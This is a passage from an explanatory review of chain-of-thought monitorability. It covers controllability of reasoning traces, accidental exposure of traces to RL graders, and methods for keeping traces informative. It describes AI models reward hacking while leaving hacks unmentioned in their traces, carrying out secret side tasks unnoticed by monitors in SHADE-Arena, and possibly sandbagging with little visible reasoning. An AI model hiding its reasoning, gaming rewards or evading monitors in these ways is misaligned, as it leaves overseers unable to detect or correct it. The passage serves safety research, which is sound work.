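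Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the few examples brought out an ability the models already had. This resembles what LIMA's 30 dialogues did for conversation. The compliance rate was still only 8.8%, the effect on accuracy was mixed, and the test included no long agent tasks. Few developers would deliberately fine-tune a model on this kind of data, but ordinary data could have a similar effect by accident. Controllability rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2. This increase was much larger than the one in the experiment, and OpenAI did not seem sure what caused it.

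*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published in November, found that RL and model-generated data can both increase controllability. This is relevant to nearly every developer, since models now write a large part of most SFT datasets.

The finding that RL can increase controllability is compatible with OpenAI's report in March that controllability fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went through RL on mathematics. The difference may come from the training tasks, since RL on mathematics alone gives a model no practice in following instructions, while RL on a broad mixture of tasks might give it a lot.

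### Why controllability is only a proxy

The tests measure whether a model follows a user's instructions about its trace, such as writing it in lowercase. Following that instruction doesn't hide anything, and the danger is a model that shapes its trace for its own reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that naturally pursue misaligned goals. Nishimura-Gasparian likewise did not show that the fine-tuned models had become harder to monitor.

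A model that controls its trace well might still describe its plans openly, because it has no reason to hide them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than any other current model, which nobody knew at its release because CoT-Control did not yet exist. That control alone does not show that its traces are misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models in Google DeepMind's comparison, so testing the version that had only been through SFT would show whether its control came from that stage.

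A model with poor control over its reasoning trace can still be hard to monitor if it doesn't need the trace to solve problems. Pachocki and colleagues therefore use the ability to solve problems without a trace as a second proxy. They found that this ability improves with some architecture changes and as base models get better at predicting text. Curators of SFT data have little influence over either. The researchers consider both proxies imperfect but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already improved markedly on both measures compared with its predecessor, and monitoring its traces is less effective.

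How much a trace reveals depends on the task. Dhoot tested eleven models by putting hints in their prompts. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint took real computation to use, they had to work through it in their traces. A model has to write out its reasoning when the task requires it, but otherwise what it writes depends on habits it learns in SFT.

Anthropic relies on the same distinction. It has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete picture of its reasoning, but it makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview does not reliably hide the step-by-step reasoning it carries out in the trace. Part of the evidence is that replacing the model's trace with a paraphrase did not make it worse at solving mathematics problems. If the original wording had carried a hidden meaning, the paraphrase should have destroyed it. But some harmful acts,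 such as deliberately doing slightly worse work, may take very little step-by-step reasoning.

### When graders read the traces

Accidents at two companies show how hard it is to keep reasoning traces from affecting RL rewards. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed traces to reward code in about 8% of the RL episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a few science and technology tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

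Anthropic's results on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, are suggestive but unclear. Among transcripts with long traces, earlier models succeeded in about 0% of cases and Mythos Preview in about 3.8%. Anthropic sees this as a modest but notable gain in control over the trace. Exposure may not explain the gain, because the same error had affected Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor, and Mythos Preview is also a far more capable model.

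Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's process more than the damage the error caused. Anthropic had already found a similar error, affecting less than 0.01% of samples, in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. Checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. It affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

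OpenAI discovered its own accident by using an automated system to search past training runs. Graders had read the traces in part of the RL for several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably not substantially harmed monitorability, mainly because access to the traces had no measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

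Redwood Research mostly agreed, judging that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. Its remaining concern was about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader penalised it only in those cases, that would be about 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). An average score would not reveal such a small effect, yet the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire. Developers would then lose a warning sign, although the traces might still show when the model was about to do something harmful. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the exposure had suppressed concerning statements of this sort.

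The two sides differ mainly over how much weak pressure it takes to change a trace. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately let graders read traces, and all but one involved more affected attempts than any released model. The pressure was not enough to change various properties of the traces. Redwood accepts this for the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident a trace sounds, but thinks mentions of misaligned goals might respond differently. It also notes that a tiny fraction of a frontier model's RL can exceed all the training in most academic experiments. OpenAI treats the exact amount of affected training as a commercial secret, so nobody outside the company can settle the question.

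Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the reward process had access to the model's reasoning traces. The run was not used for any production model. During it, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

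In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The access therefore probably caused the decline, although Google compared only two runs. At the end, almost two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the traces, so a monitor would have lost much but not all of its power.

RL can make reasoning traces easier to monitor. Earlier work had reported that monitorability improves early in RL on problems with checkable answers, even when it isn't a training target. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied this kind of training across several model families and found that the improvement depends strongly on the data, especially its diversity. A developer who trains on a narrow set of problems may therefore miss an improvement that a broader set would have brought.

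### Leave traces alone, make them readable or train them to inform

Developers who want to keep reasoning traces useful for monitoring can avoid training on them as far as possible, as OpenAI does for RL. This removes the most obvious incentive for models to hide their reasoning, but it doesn't address spillover. It can also leave traces rude, confusing or harmful, which gives developers more reason to hide them from customers.

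The policy is hard to apply in SFT because curators who include traces have to choose which ones to use. A curator could keep every trace that accompanies an acceptable answer, regardless of the trace's content. That avoids the silence problem, but the student may also learn from traces in which the teacher seriously considers cheating before deciding against it. Leaving out all traces removes the problem, but the student then misses most of what reasoning data teaches.

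Open-weight developers commonly train models to write readable reasoning traces. DeepSeek had good reason to do this, since R1-Zero mixed languages in a way that was hard for people to follow, and readable traces are also easier to monitor. But a readable trace may not reflect the model's reasons, and a tidy derivation can hide a guess better than a messy one. Filtering traces for language and format is the least risky, because these seldom depend on what the model intended. The riskiest approach is to filter for good intentions or sound attitudes without also checking the model's actions.

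Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose to reward the property itself. They add a stage after the usual training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure of information is mutual information, which for a trace *C* and an answer *A* to a request *x* is

$$I(C; A \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid x, c)}{p(a \mid x)}\right]$$

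Suppose a model gives a safe answer to a certain request half the time and a harmful one the other half. If its trace reads the same in both cases, the trace carries no information about which answer will follow. If an observer can predict the answer from the trace with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the trace carries 0.53 bits. If the observer can always tell from the trace which answer will follow, it carries 1 bit.

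The method needs no monitor and no labels for good and bad traces, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models without this loss of monitorability, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

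The approach is promising, particularly for repairing traits that a model has inherited through SFT. However, it requires another training stage and puts direct pressure on the traces, which OpenAI's policy was meant to avoid. The reward also depends on how informative a trace is about what the model will do, not why. A trace that gives the exact code the model is about to write is therefore highly informative, even if it leaves out that the code is meant to fool the tests. Text can also be informative without being readable to people, so a developer would still have to check that the traces remain in plain language.

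Developers who favour reading traces combine it with other methods. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews its work, automated investigations and people who respond to the findings. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends treating traces as one layer among several, partly because very capable models may eventually learn to hide their intentions deliberately.
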